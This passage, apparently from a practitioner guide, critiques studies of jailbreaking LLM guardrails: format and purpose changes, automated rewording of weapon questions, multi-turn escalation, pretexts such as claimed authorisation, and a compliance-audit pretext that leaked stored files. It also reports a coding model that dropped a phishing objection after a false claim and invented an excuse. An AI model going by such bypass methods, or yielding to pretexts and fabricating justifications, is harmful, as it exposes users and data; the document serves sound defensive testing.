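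| Target | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Input, words | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Input, purpose | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Output, words | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Output, purpose | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Across the three models, the rate was 13% for techniques aimed at the wording of the input, 60% for those aimed at its purpose, and 72% to 79% for those aimed at the output. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that output defences are the weakest.

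That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. As the researchers acknowledge, the techniques aimed at the output also included the innocent-sounding purpose used against the input. Their results should therefore be compared with 60%, not 13%, which means the change to the output adds 12 to 19 points. For Claude, asking for a different layout added only six points on average (45% to 51%), but the rates varied by layout, from 24% for a comparison table to 74% for a breakdown into components.

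Results for the techniques aimed at the output's purpose also depend on the grader's judgment, because these techniques replace a question about committing a crime with one about detecting or investigating it. A model that answers with sound defensive advice may have behaved well, but a grader could still count the answer as a failure.

The spelling results are more convincing. Substituting characters and splitting a request into pieces both succeeded less often than the plain request on all three models. On Gemini, substitution lowered the weighted rate from 21% to 15%. Manual review found that the models often recognised the disguise and refused because of it. An altered request that gets past a small detector, as in Mindgard's tests, may therefore still fail at a large model.

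### Whether a black-box tester can identify a layer

When prohibited content reaches the user, every layer has let it through, but a tester can't tell from the leak alone whether the output filter is weak, switched off or missing. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju call their four checkpoints an abstraction and make no claim about how the three systems work inside. Their 72% to 79% therefore measures how often certain kinds of request succeeded against the whole system, not how often any output filter missed prohibited content.

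Blocked requests are more informative because at least one layer stopped them and may leave a trace. According to Microsoft, a prompt that its filter blocks returns a 400 error, while a filtered answer can come back with "content_filter" in the field that gives the reason the model stopped.

 

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks. It scored a provider's block as a safe stop if no harm had yet occurred, but as a failure to complete the work if the task was legitimate.

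A tester who sees only the finished application may not see any of this. The bank's developers can show the same polite message for an input block, an output block and a model's refusal. The tester can still look for patterns, because a filter's stock message should be identical every time, while a model tends to vary the wording of its refusals.

Timing can also help show which layer caused a block. Deng and colleagues (2024), whose work Dhahbi and Thimmaraju build on, timed the responses of ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat and concluded that these services checked both requests and answers. A block that arrives before the model could have written anything probably comes from the input filter, and one that arrives after a long wait probably comes from the output filter. But a model's refusal is usually short and quick too, so timing is least useful for telling refusals from input-filter blocks,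 the two cases testers most often confuse.

*Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) describes a method for testing whether an application uses a particular known filter, with separate tests for inputs and outputs. The tester needs a candidate filter to start with, and a positive result identifies that filter but doesn't show which layer blocked a particular request.

An easier option for a tester working for the customer is to have the customer ban an invented word in the filter, first in requests only and then in answers only. In each case, the tester sends a harmless message that contains the word and asks for a harmless answer that uses it, then notes what the application displays and how long it takes. Because the model has no reason to refuse a nonsense word, any block must come from the filter, so the tester learns what each kind of block looks like before sending a real attack. For attacks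 that succeed, the customer still has to supply the logs or switch the layers off one at a time.

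## Unit 42's automated variation of queries

Quarkslab's testers got their leak only after a person thought of a different kind of request. Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken*, published in March 2026, describes an automated approach. A program repeatedly rewords a prohibited request at random, and the testers count the versions that get through. Of 400 reworded requests, 392 got past a standalone content filter. Unit 42 concludes that the filter is very sensitive to wording, but it gives no result for the original requests, which the filter may also have let through.

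### Fuzzing in software testing

Fuzzing finds faults in software by automatically giving it large numbers of unusual inputs. To check a program that opens images, a tester might feed it a million damaged files and watch for crashes, memory errors or leaked data. Purely random damage wastes most attempts because the program often rejects the file before running any complicated code. Modern fuzzers therefore use feedback. If a damaged image makes the program run code that earlier images didn't reach, the fuzzer keeps that image and changes it further.

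A genetic algorithm is a common way to organise the search. It scores each input with a "fitness function", keeps the higher-scoring ones, and changes or combines them to make the next batch.

Language models are harder to fuzz than conventional software. A crash is obvious, but someone has to judge whether a model's answer contains prohibited content. A flat refusal also gives the fuzzer little feedback.

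### The loop and its budget

Unit 42 started with four questions about how to build weapons, using the keywords "bomb", "napalm", "ordnance" and "torpedo". Its program produced 100 variants of each question, with up to 50 random changes in each variant. Unit 42 then sent all 400 variants to four targets: a closed model, two open models, and an open content filter that labels a prompt as harmful or benign. It doesn't name the targets but says all four came out in 2024 or 2025.

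An attack on a model succeeded if the answer contained information about the explosive's ingredients, and an attack on the filter succeeded if it labelled the variant benign.

| Target | Bomb | Napalm | Ordnance | Torpedo | All 400 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 5 | 16 | 8 | 90 | 119 (30%) |
| Open model 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 (2%) |
| Open model 2 | 20 | 63 | 24 | 75 | 182 (46%) |
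| Open content filter | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 | 392 (98%) |

The program can score an answer, for example by counting negative phrases, and keep changing the request until something works. But this feedback probably contributed little to these results, because every target received the same variants. A search guided by each model's answers would have produced different variants for each model. Techzine's *AI chatbots can still tell you how to make a bomb* describes 100 generations of natural selection, but the 100 in the results is the number of variants per question. A search that relied on feedback might do better.

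When the work began in 2024, the testers tried a model from the same family, about four versions older, and found similar rates. They acknowledge that this wasn't a controlled comparison.

### The missing baseline

Unit 42 doesn't report sending the four original questions to any of the four targets, though it says a language model would probably refuse such a question. If the filter would have blocked all four, its 98% miss rate on the reworded versions is strong evidence that rewording defeats it. But if it would have passed all four, rewording made it very slightly better at catching the questions.

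Without the filter's name, readers also can't check what its developers trained it to catch. A prompt-attack detector, for example, could reasonably pass a plain question about a torpedo. Filters designed to detect harmful content can also miss most published harmful prompts, as Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B did in Young's study.

Sending the four original questions to the filter would have taken seconds, but four results are too few for a good baseline. A better baseline would use perhaps 25 ordinary rewordings of each question, written by people. The testers could also make the same random changes to harmless questions to see whether the filter distinguishes harmful from harmless text at all.

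The closed model's 90 successes on torpedoes also need a baseline. Encyclopaedias describe the parts of a torpedo, so the model might answer the plain question nearly every time, and the success criterion is broad enough to count such an answer. The report's example of a success is a list of the main components of ordnance, including explosive fills and propellants.

Results from one unnamed filter can't show that content filters are particularly vulnerable, though Techzine repeats that conclusion. In Unit 42's own comparison of cloud platforms, two of the three input filters blocked about nine in ten attacks.

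### What automation adds

Automation makes it easy to test related topics, which matters because results can differ widely between them. The closed model's success rate was 5% for "bomb" and 90% for "torpedo", so testing either topic alone would have been misleading. Torpedoes account for 90 of the model's 119 successes, and without them its overall rate falls from 30% to 10%. Even four topics are too few to treat the 30% as an estimate for weapons in general.

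A program can also rerun the same test whenever something changes. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of 1Password, wants model updates and prompt changes to trigger a predefined set of attacks automatically. A generator can supply the new variants that a retest needs in addition to the old ones.

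Automated tests can also measure an attacker's cost. The more resistant open model gave nine successful answers to 400 queries, or about one for every 44. At a hypothetical price of one cent per query, each success would cost about 44 cents. Someone also has to read the answers to find the successes. If each answer takes a minute to read, finding one success takes about 44 minutes, and that labor costs far more than the queries. Testers therefore tend to automate the judging too.

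### What automation gets wrong

Unit 42 describes its variants as preserving the meaning of the original request, but random changes can remove or scramble the words that carry it. The results allow a rough check. On "bomb", the three models gave 5, 1 and 20 successful answers, so between 20 and 26 different variants drew a successful answer from at least one model. Across all four questions, the same calculation gives between 197 and 243 of the 400 variants. The other 157 to 203 drew none, either because the models refused them or because too little of the question was left to answer.

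As in Mindgard's tests, if the filter labels a garbled variant "benign", that counts as a failure even if the label is right. A model fails only if it still produces the prohibited information, so the filter's results are hard to compare with the models'.

Automated judges make mistakes as well, and false alarms do the most damage when real successes are rare. Take a judge that recognises every real success but also flags 5% of harmless answers. Given the 400 answers from the more resistant open model, it would flag the nine real successes and about 20 harmless answers. The tester would report a success rate of 7% instead of 2%, and about two-thirds of the reported successes would be false. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

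measured rate = (share of real successes flagged × true rate) + (share of failures flagged × (1 − true rate))

They also show that knowing the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to correct the measured attack success rate. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because most of the judge's errors are missed successes on the first system and false alarms on the second.

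*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers, all from attacks on open models. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But a different automated judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, so the samples leave out most of the plain refusals, which judges usually classify correctly. The study is therefore stronger evidence that adding a second automated judge helps little than that automated judges perform near chance on all answers.

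People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but the counts fit its statement that the number of answers falls as the harm rating rises.) One of the attacks, Best-of-N, resembles Unit 42's method in that it changes the request at random and tries again, up to 10,000 times. Each try gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack, but the lowest once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

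The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are really harmful and the errors are independent, ten flagged answers have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful answer. But the judge will often make the same mistake on similar answers, so a person should still read some of them. Adding more judges helps less, because the judges in the study sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

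Automation can also inflate the number of findings. Thousands of damaged files may trigger the same bug in an image program, so software testers group crashes by where in the code they happen. Testers have no equally reliable way to group a language model's failures. The 392 variants that passed the filter came from four questions and a limited set of words, and they may all reflect one weakness. A tester can look for shared weaknesses by undoing the changes to each variant one at a time until it no longer passes the filter, then grouping the variants by the change that made the difference.

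### Conversations that adapt to refusals

Unit 42's program sends each variant as a separate request. A human attacker can instead reply to a refusal by giving a reason for asking or breaking the task into smaller questions. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the network equipment company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 30,090 single prompts with 6,986 attacks made in conversations of this kind, across 15 closed models.

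Cisco tested the models' built-in protections, not finished products with system prompts and content filters, so its results don't directly measure how often a managed filter fails.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks in conversation that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
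| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco's earlier study of eight open models, reported that attacks spread over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. In the new study, single prompts succeeded more often than conversations against all three Amazon models.

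With the same goals, an attacker who can adapt to refusals should do at least as well as one limited to single prompts, because he can open with the best single prompt and adapt only if it fails. The Amazon results therefore suggest that the two tests differed in other ways, such as in their requests or tactics. The single prompts already included tricks such as impersonation and paraphrase, so they weren't a plain baseline.

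*MultiBreak* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using the same harmful goals for both kinds of attack, and still finds that conversations expose more weaknesses. Some messages in those conversations look harmless when sent alone, so a customer should find out whether its filter checks the whole conversation or only the latest message.

Conversations also give the attacker more tries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a method's higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to change course, or a larger search budget. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of single prompts succeeded. Five independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 13% of the time, which would account for nearly half of the gap between 2.74% and the 24.68% success rate in conversations. A fair test would give single-prompt and conversational attackers the same number of queries and count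 success per goal.

In Conley and Chang's breakdown by tactic, the average success rate ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role play. For every tactic, though, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of tactic. Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast also mattered much more than tactic, halving the success rate of attacks in conversation. These figures depend on success labels that came from an earlier stage of Cisco's process and that Conley and Chang didn't recheck.

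### Vassilev's argument that some prompt always works

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims to prove that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. He is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and his argument adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. In the preprint, Vassilev (2025) sets out the proof roughly as follows:

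1. A policy prohibits infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a prohibited prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many prohibited prompts.
3. Imagine a checker that can prove the statement for at least one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs, stop at the first proven case and output that prompt. Apart from the number *n*, which takes up about log₂ *n* bits, this program has a fixed length, so for a large enough *n* it is shorter than *n*.
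4. A short program would then have output a prompt that only longer programs can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

The unprovable statement concerns how far a program can compress the prompt, but a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about compression. The preprint even defines the prohibited prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the filter has already stopped the prompts in the proof. A filter that blocks every message is a simple counterexample, because it lets nothing through even though the statement about compression remains unprovable.

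Vassilev's conclusion also depends on two assumptions, that the filter must let ordinary messages through and that an attacker can always make a harmful request look like one of them. He supports the second with examples of ambiguous language, such as a question about breaking bank encryption that could come from a historian, an academic or a thief. This assumption is plausible and fits the results of every test described so far, but it rests on experience with language and filters rather than on Gödel's theorem.

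Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real models, which limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though astronomical. In this version, the statement about compression may be false for every prohibited prompt. Vassilev treats the checker's failure to prove the statement as confirmation of the theorem, but a checker should fail to prove a false statement. A practical limit remains, because nobody has the computing power to test every prompt that fits. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys such theorems and reports a similar problem, that some have implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

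### The attacker's cost

Even if a working prompt always exists, customers need to know how hard it is to find. Vassilev says his proof gives attackers no method for finding one. In NIST's announcement of the paper, he says the aim is that new exploits should take more resources to find than attackers have.

A tester whose queries all fail can still report a minimum for that cost. By the rule of three, *n* failures in a row put the success rate below 3/*n*, so an attacker using the same method would need at least *n*/3 queries per success on average. After 400 failures, the minimum is 133 queries, or $1.33 at one cent per query. To show that an attack costs at least $1,000, the tester would need 300,000 failures, which would cost $3,000. The minimum is always a third of what the tester spent on queries.

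Providers can raise the attacker's cost by suspending accounts, without improving the detector. At a success rate of 1% and a cent per query, an attacker spends about $1 per success. If the provider suspends accounts after ten blocked messages and a new account costs $5, the attacker needs about ten accounts per success, which raises the cost to about $50. Suspensions already hinder research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out closed models partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful queries.

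This works less well if the attacker can run a copy of the filter locally, search for free and send only the finished prompt. He can also reuse a successful prompt. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev warns that after attackers exploit a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another. Testers should therefore report the cost of finding a bypass separately from the cost of reusing it, which may be close to zero until the provider fixes the fault.

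## How an assessment is agreed, graded and repeated

Many companies that test safety filters also sell them. One of these companies, Enkrypt AI, has published two studies that include its competitors' products. One of the studies, *When Guardrails Bend*, covers 2,160 red-team attack attempts on filters from Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. On the study's public page, Enkrypt claims to have found critical security gaps but gives no success rates, settings or method, and readers have to request the report. The page names five products, so the attempts might be 432 different attacks on each product, or a few attacks in many variants.

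### A comparison by a company that sells filters

Enkrypt's other study gives scores for every product. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested 22 filters and filter configurations, including Enkrypt's own, on five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly harmless prompts. These are F1 scores on the attacks, where 1 is perfect:

| Attack set | Who built it | Azure | Bedrock | Enkrypt | NeMo Guardrails |
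|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Enkrypt | 0.010 | 0.922 | 0.904 | 0.978 |
| Long prompts | Enkrypt | 0.773 | 0.819 | 1.000 | 0.840 |
| Advanced jailbreaks | Enkrypt | 0.077 | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| WildJailbreak | Others | 0.162 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.917 |
| XTRAM injections | Others | 0.816 | 0.854 | 0.941 | 0.937 |

Amazon's filter beat Enkrypt's on two of the three datasets Enkrypt built, even though Enkrypt could have an advantage on its own data, especially if it trained its filter on similar attacks.

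The long prompts have more effect on the ranking. Enkrypt's researchers aimed them at filters that can read only a limited amount of text, and no other product scored above 0.84. Averaged over all five sets, Enkrypt's filter narrowly beats Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, by 0.935 to 0.929. Without the long prompts, NeMo leads by 0.95 to 0.92. Attackers can write long prompts too, so the weakness is real, but a tester who decides how many sets target it can decide who comes first. (NeMo also took about 0.7 seconds per check on the attacks and Enkrypt's filter 0.05, so a customer might prefer Enkrypt's anyway.)

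Azure's scores look more like a problem with the test. If SAGE contains only attacks, an F1 score of 0.010 means that Azure caught about 0.5% of them, whereas Li and colleagues found that Microsoft's filter caught 84% of theirs. Kumar and colleagues don't state which of Azure's filters they used or at what threshold. It is also unclear whether the filters received prompts or answers. The paper describes sending each prompt to a model and the model's answer to the filter, but the language models that served as filters were told to judge user queries. If Azure was checking answers, some may have been refusals, which it should allow.

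Bedrock may have had the opposite problem. It scored 0.112 on a public collection of harmless prompts, many of which ask the model to play a role. If all of them are in fact harmless, Bedrock blocked about 94% of them. A lower filter strength might have let more of them through and missed more attacks, but the paper doesn't state Bedrock's settings either. The study can't establish its main claim, that stronger security always reduces usability, because it didn't test the same filter at several thresholds.

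In their discussion of the attacks, Kumar and colleagues praise Enkrypt's filter and criticise Microsoft's but don't mention Amazon's. A client that hires a tester selling its own filter can ask for every product's settings, invite the other providers to check them before the test, and supply some of the test prompts itself.

### What the client and the tester settle first

The tester needs written permission that names the application, the accounts and the dates. Ideally, the client provides a staging copy with invented customer records and connects any tools to a sandbox, so that a successful attack can't issue a real refund. The copy should use the same guardrail version, tier and strength as the live application. On Amazon's service, the client should also record how the application tags user text, including whether it gives the tags a new random suffix with each request, as AWS recommends.

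The two sides then have to agree on what counts as prohibited content. The client can grade a few dozen borderline answers in advance, which should expose most disagreements. When Microsoft decides whether to investigate a report of harmful content, it considers how detailed the answer is and whether the information is already available. Those criteria would have helped with Unit 42's torpedo questions. For attacks on tools, the tester should check the tool's log instead of the chat, because the assistant may have sent money, for example, even if it refused in the chat.

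The query budget depends on how small a risk the client wants to rule out. If 300 attempts in a technique family all fail, the rule of three puts that family's success rate below about 1%, so 12 families need 3,600 attempts. At a minute per answer, reading the results would take 60 hours. If the client can pay for only 600 attempts, the tester can either cover two families to the same standard or make 50 attempts in each of the 12, for a bound of about 6% per family. The client should choose before testing starts.

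Successful attacks also produce harmful text, which somebody has to store. Barking Iguana's *Red-Teaming a Bedrock Application*, a practitioner's guide written with some help from a language model, warns that Amazon's invocation logs will record every test attack and answer in full. The client and tester should agree who can read those logs and when to delete them. They should also rule out some tests. No tester should try to generate child sexual abuse material, and Microsoft's security team doesn't accept reports about it, instead directing people to the reporting tools in its products.

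### Permission from the provider

A client can't give permission on behalf of its cloud provider. According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, customers may test their own infrastructure without prior approval, but only for services on a list. Barking Iguana reports that the list includes Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a related service, but not Bedrock itself. This omission could matter, because AWS's *Load and penetration testing* gives absence from the same list as a reason customers can't run penetration tests on Amazon's call-centre service.

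AWS's *Prompt injection security* tells Bedrock customers to test their applications regularly for prompt injection, for example by penetration testing. AWS guidance quoted in 2024 on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, allows customers to test resources in their own accounts but not AWS services. The most natural reading is that a bank may attack its own assistant but not Bedrock. A test of the filter alone is harder to classify, because the bank owns the configuration and Amazon owns the detector.

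AWS encourages researchers to send their plans for review, so a careful tester would do so. The review may take time, as Barking Iguana notes that AWS wants at least two weeks' notice of covert attack simulations. Testers who plan to send many queries have another reason to ask, since AWS's disclosure programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne prohibits tests that involve excessive traffic unless AWS has explicitly authorised them.

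AWS also promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. They have to stop testing if they encounter real user data, report a potential security problem within 72 hours, and give AWS reasonable time to fix it before they publish. A tester whose contract forbids sharing findings with anyone but the client can't meet the 72-hour deadline, so the contract should allow reports to AWS. The promise doesn't bind other companies, including those that make the non-Amazon models many Bedrock applications use.

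Microsoft requires penetration tests of its systems to follow its Security Testing Rules of Engagement.

### Whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft grades an attack by what the attacker gains. It rates a prompt injection "Critical" if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating falls to "Important". Microsoft treats attacks that produce only harmful text as content issues, which it classifies as in or out of scope but doesn't rate for severity. It doesn't consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability, so part of what Quarkslab's testers were trying to obtain wouldn't qualify.

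Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks from its rewards when they affected only the user's own session, but accepted the extraction of a system prompt that contained sensitive information. Its newer AI reward programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, October 2025). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google wants people to report content problems through the product instead.

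Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives practical reasons for the exclusion. A jailbreak's effect on other users is hard to assess, and the supply of jailbreaks may be endless. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Such a programme would find Unit 42's 392 successful variants very hard to handle.

AWS doesn't say whether it accepts reports of filter bypasses. Its HackerOne rules don't mention guardrails, and they mention jailbreaks only for phones. AWS asks researchers to consider the security impact and realistic attack scenarios, and it counts several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause as one. It has handled at least one AI problem as a security matter, issuing a bulletin and updates for two AI coding tools after researchers found that certain commands could run without the user's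 confirmation (AWS, 2025).

These policies leave a gap for managed filters, which exist to stop prohibited text. A bypass that produces only prohibited text is a failure of the product even if the provider doesn't call it a vulnerability. In 2024, however, Microsoft rated Mindgard's report on Prompt Shield as moderate. A tester whose report falls outside the provider's security programme can still send it to customer support, or to a third party that pays for jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, for example, has one category for attacks that affect only a model's output and another for attacks that make an application read, write or execute something without authorisation.

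### Severity depends on what the assistant can reach

Microsoft (2024) argued that a jailbreak shouldn't have its own severity rating, because the same technique can embarrass one company and put another's customers at risk. A case from the security firm Synack illustrates this.

gfuzzer (2026), in *How a Single Prompt Bypassed Amazon Bedrock's Content Moderation*, describes a client's application that passed user requests to a model on Bedrock. The code between them ran on Lambda, an Amazon service, and had broad permission to read files in the company's cloud storage. The application checked requests with regular expressions, which caught obviously malicious words. gfuzzer made his request look like a routine compliance audit, and the model's reply contained details of the stored files and part of their contents. The application then logged that reply or returned excerpts of it, so he could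 retrieve more data by repeating the process.

This was serious because of the code's permissions. If the code had been able to read only the public help pages, the same request would have produced nothing worth stealing. gfuzzer recommends limiting the permissions, separating user text from instructions, and checking the model's output against a list of allowed values before the application acts on it. The client can limit the permissions without knowing which wording an attacker will use.

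The title overstates what the case shows about Amazon's filter. gfuzzer recommends activating Bedrock Guardrails, so the client may not have had it on. He also asked for part of a file in encoded form. The request therefore combined a pretext with a change of format, and the account doesn't show which mattered. His lab reproduction demonstrates the unsafe code and permissions, but it uses a different model and no Amazon filter, so it can't show whether the client's filter was on or which part of the request mattered.

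A report should give severity and success rate separately. An attack that works 60% of the time on an assistant that can read only public documents may be less urgent than one that works 1% of the time on an assistant that can read every customer's file. Barking Iguana similarly ranks attacks that trigger a tool above those that only produce text.

### How much effort format tests deserve

Real attackers may not bother with unusual formats. *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, analyses prompt logs and other files from people who used AI for hacking, fraud and vulnerability research. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, the user just claimed to have permission and the model complied.

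Users claimed that they owned the target, or that the work was for a hacking competition or a bug bounty. Some wrote the claim into the assistant's memory to avoid repeating it each session. Others split the work into harmless-looking pieces or replaced incriminating verbs with neutral ones. In one case, a model objected that a bulk email campaign was close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. The user claimed that the recipients were his former customers, and the model withdrew its objection and invented an explanation for the evidence against him.

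This is valuable evidence of what some attackers do, but it probably underrepresents more careful attackers, who may also use more elaborate techniques. Talos found the material because the hackers had accidentally exposed it online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos also describes individual cases and doesn't report how many logs it examined or what share of requests succeeded.

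The logs also come mostly from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, so they contain little evidence about managed filters on a bank's chat assistant. A coding assistant has legitimate reasons to help with security work. Talos acknowledges that it often couldn't tell whether a user's claim was true, and the model was right to comply when the claim was true.

Talos concludes that guardrails accomplished little, but its cases are more mixed. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and others repeatedly prompted users for proof that a test was legitimate. But one user got around refusals by switching to an uncensored model, and another met resistance only after the assistant had built his attack tool.

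The absence of encoding in the Talos logs does not show that encoding fails, because attackers have no reason to disguise a request if a plain lie works. They may start encoding requests once filters catch the lie. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a commentary on the logs by the consultancy Convective, recommends testing mundane pretexts first. This order makes sense for the input filter and the model, where a false claim can make a prohibited request look acceptable.

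A change of layout can make personal data harder for an output filter to recognise, as Kirk found. A claim of permission may persuade the model to reveal a customer's name, but it doesn't make the name harder for the filter to recognise. A bank whose main concern is leaked records should therefore spend a large share of its testing budget on format tests. A company worried about harmful advice should probably spend more on pretexts and ordinary conversation, with a smaller set of format tests that a program can run cheaply.

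Better filtering can't fully solve the problem of false claims, because neither a filter nor a model can verify them from the conversation alone. Convective cites advice from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, to enforce authorisation in the systems behind the model. In the bank's case, the refund system would check whether the customer was entitled to a refund, regardless of what the customer had told the model.

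### What a finding should contain

A finding should let the client repeat the attack, judge its importance and check the repair. This invented example for the bank's assistant includes the main items:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Guardrail version 7, Standard tier, names masked in answers; model version, system-prompt version, region and test dates |
| Technique family | Requests for customer records in an unusual layout |
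| Success | A customer's full name reaches a user who isn't entitled to see it |
| Result | 27 successes in 300 attempts (9%; 95% confidence interval 6–13%) |
| Comparison | 1 success in 300 requests for the same records in plain prose |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 3 of 500 (0.6%) |
| Severity | High, because the assistant can retrieve any customer's record |
| Repair | A denied topic covering requests for records in bulk or in unusual layouts |
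| Retest | 2 successes in 300 attempts (0.7%); 21 of 500 harmless prompts blocked (4.2%) |

The comparison with plain prose shows that the layout caused most of the leaks. The denied topic stopped most of them, but the assistant now blocks seven times as many harmless prompts (last row), which might change the client's mind about the repair. Limiting each user to his own record would fix the underlying problem and shouldn't block anyone's question. Amazon also allows only 30 denied topics per guardrail, according to Barking Iguana, so a client that adds one for every finding will eventually run out.

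The tester should keep the exact prompts in a restricted appendix, with enough detail for the client and provider to reproduce the result. Quarkslab's replays showed that a single odd answer needs checking before it goes into the main report.

### Retesting after a repair or an update

A repair that did nothing can pass a small retest. If the attack still works 9% of the time, there is a 15% chance that 20 attempts will all fail (0.91^20). With 100 attempts, the chance is less than one in 10,000. The retest also needs new prompts from the same family, as a retest of Kirk's technique would.

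Clients should repeat the tests even when they haven't changed anything, because providers can retrain a filter without telling them. AWS doesn't promise a public notice for every fix. It issues CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, only for problems that meet a minimum severity score and either require customers to act or could become public. AWS could therefore fix or weaken a detector on its own servers while the customer's guardrail version stayed the same.

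Changes to the rest of the application can also reopen old faults, even if the filter stays the same. Barking Iguana gives the hypothetical example of a team that upgrades its model and reruns its stored attacks. Most still fail, but one now makes the assistant attempt a refund and another reveals the system prompt. Barking Iguana, like Nancy Wang of 1Password, recommends rerunning the stored attacks automatically after such changes and adding each new attack that a human tester finds.

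A test suite should run each attack more than once. Thirty runs have a 96% chance of catching an attack that works 10% of the time. The suite should also include harmless prompts.

Even a good test suite measures a filter's performance only on the attacks and harmless messages in it. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91% of Young's public prompts correctly but averaged 68% across the 13 datasets that Faulkner and colleagues used. The client should therefore add new harmless examples as its customers' questions change, using real messages where its privacy rules allow and invented ones otherwise.
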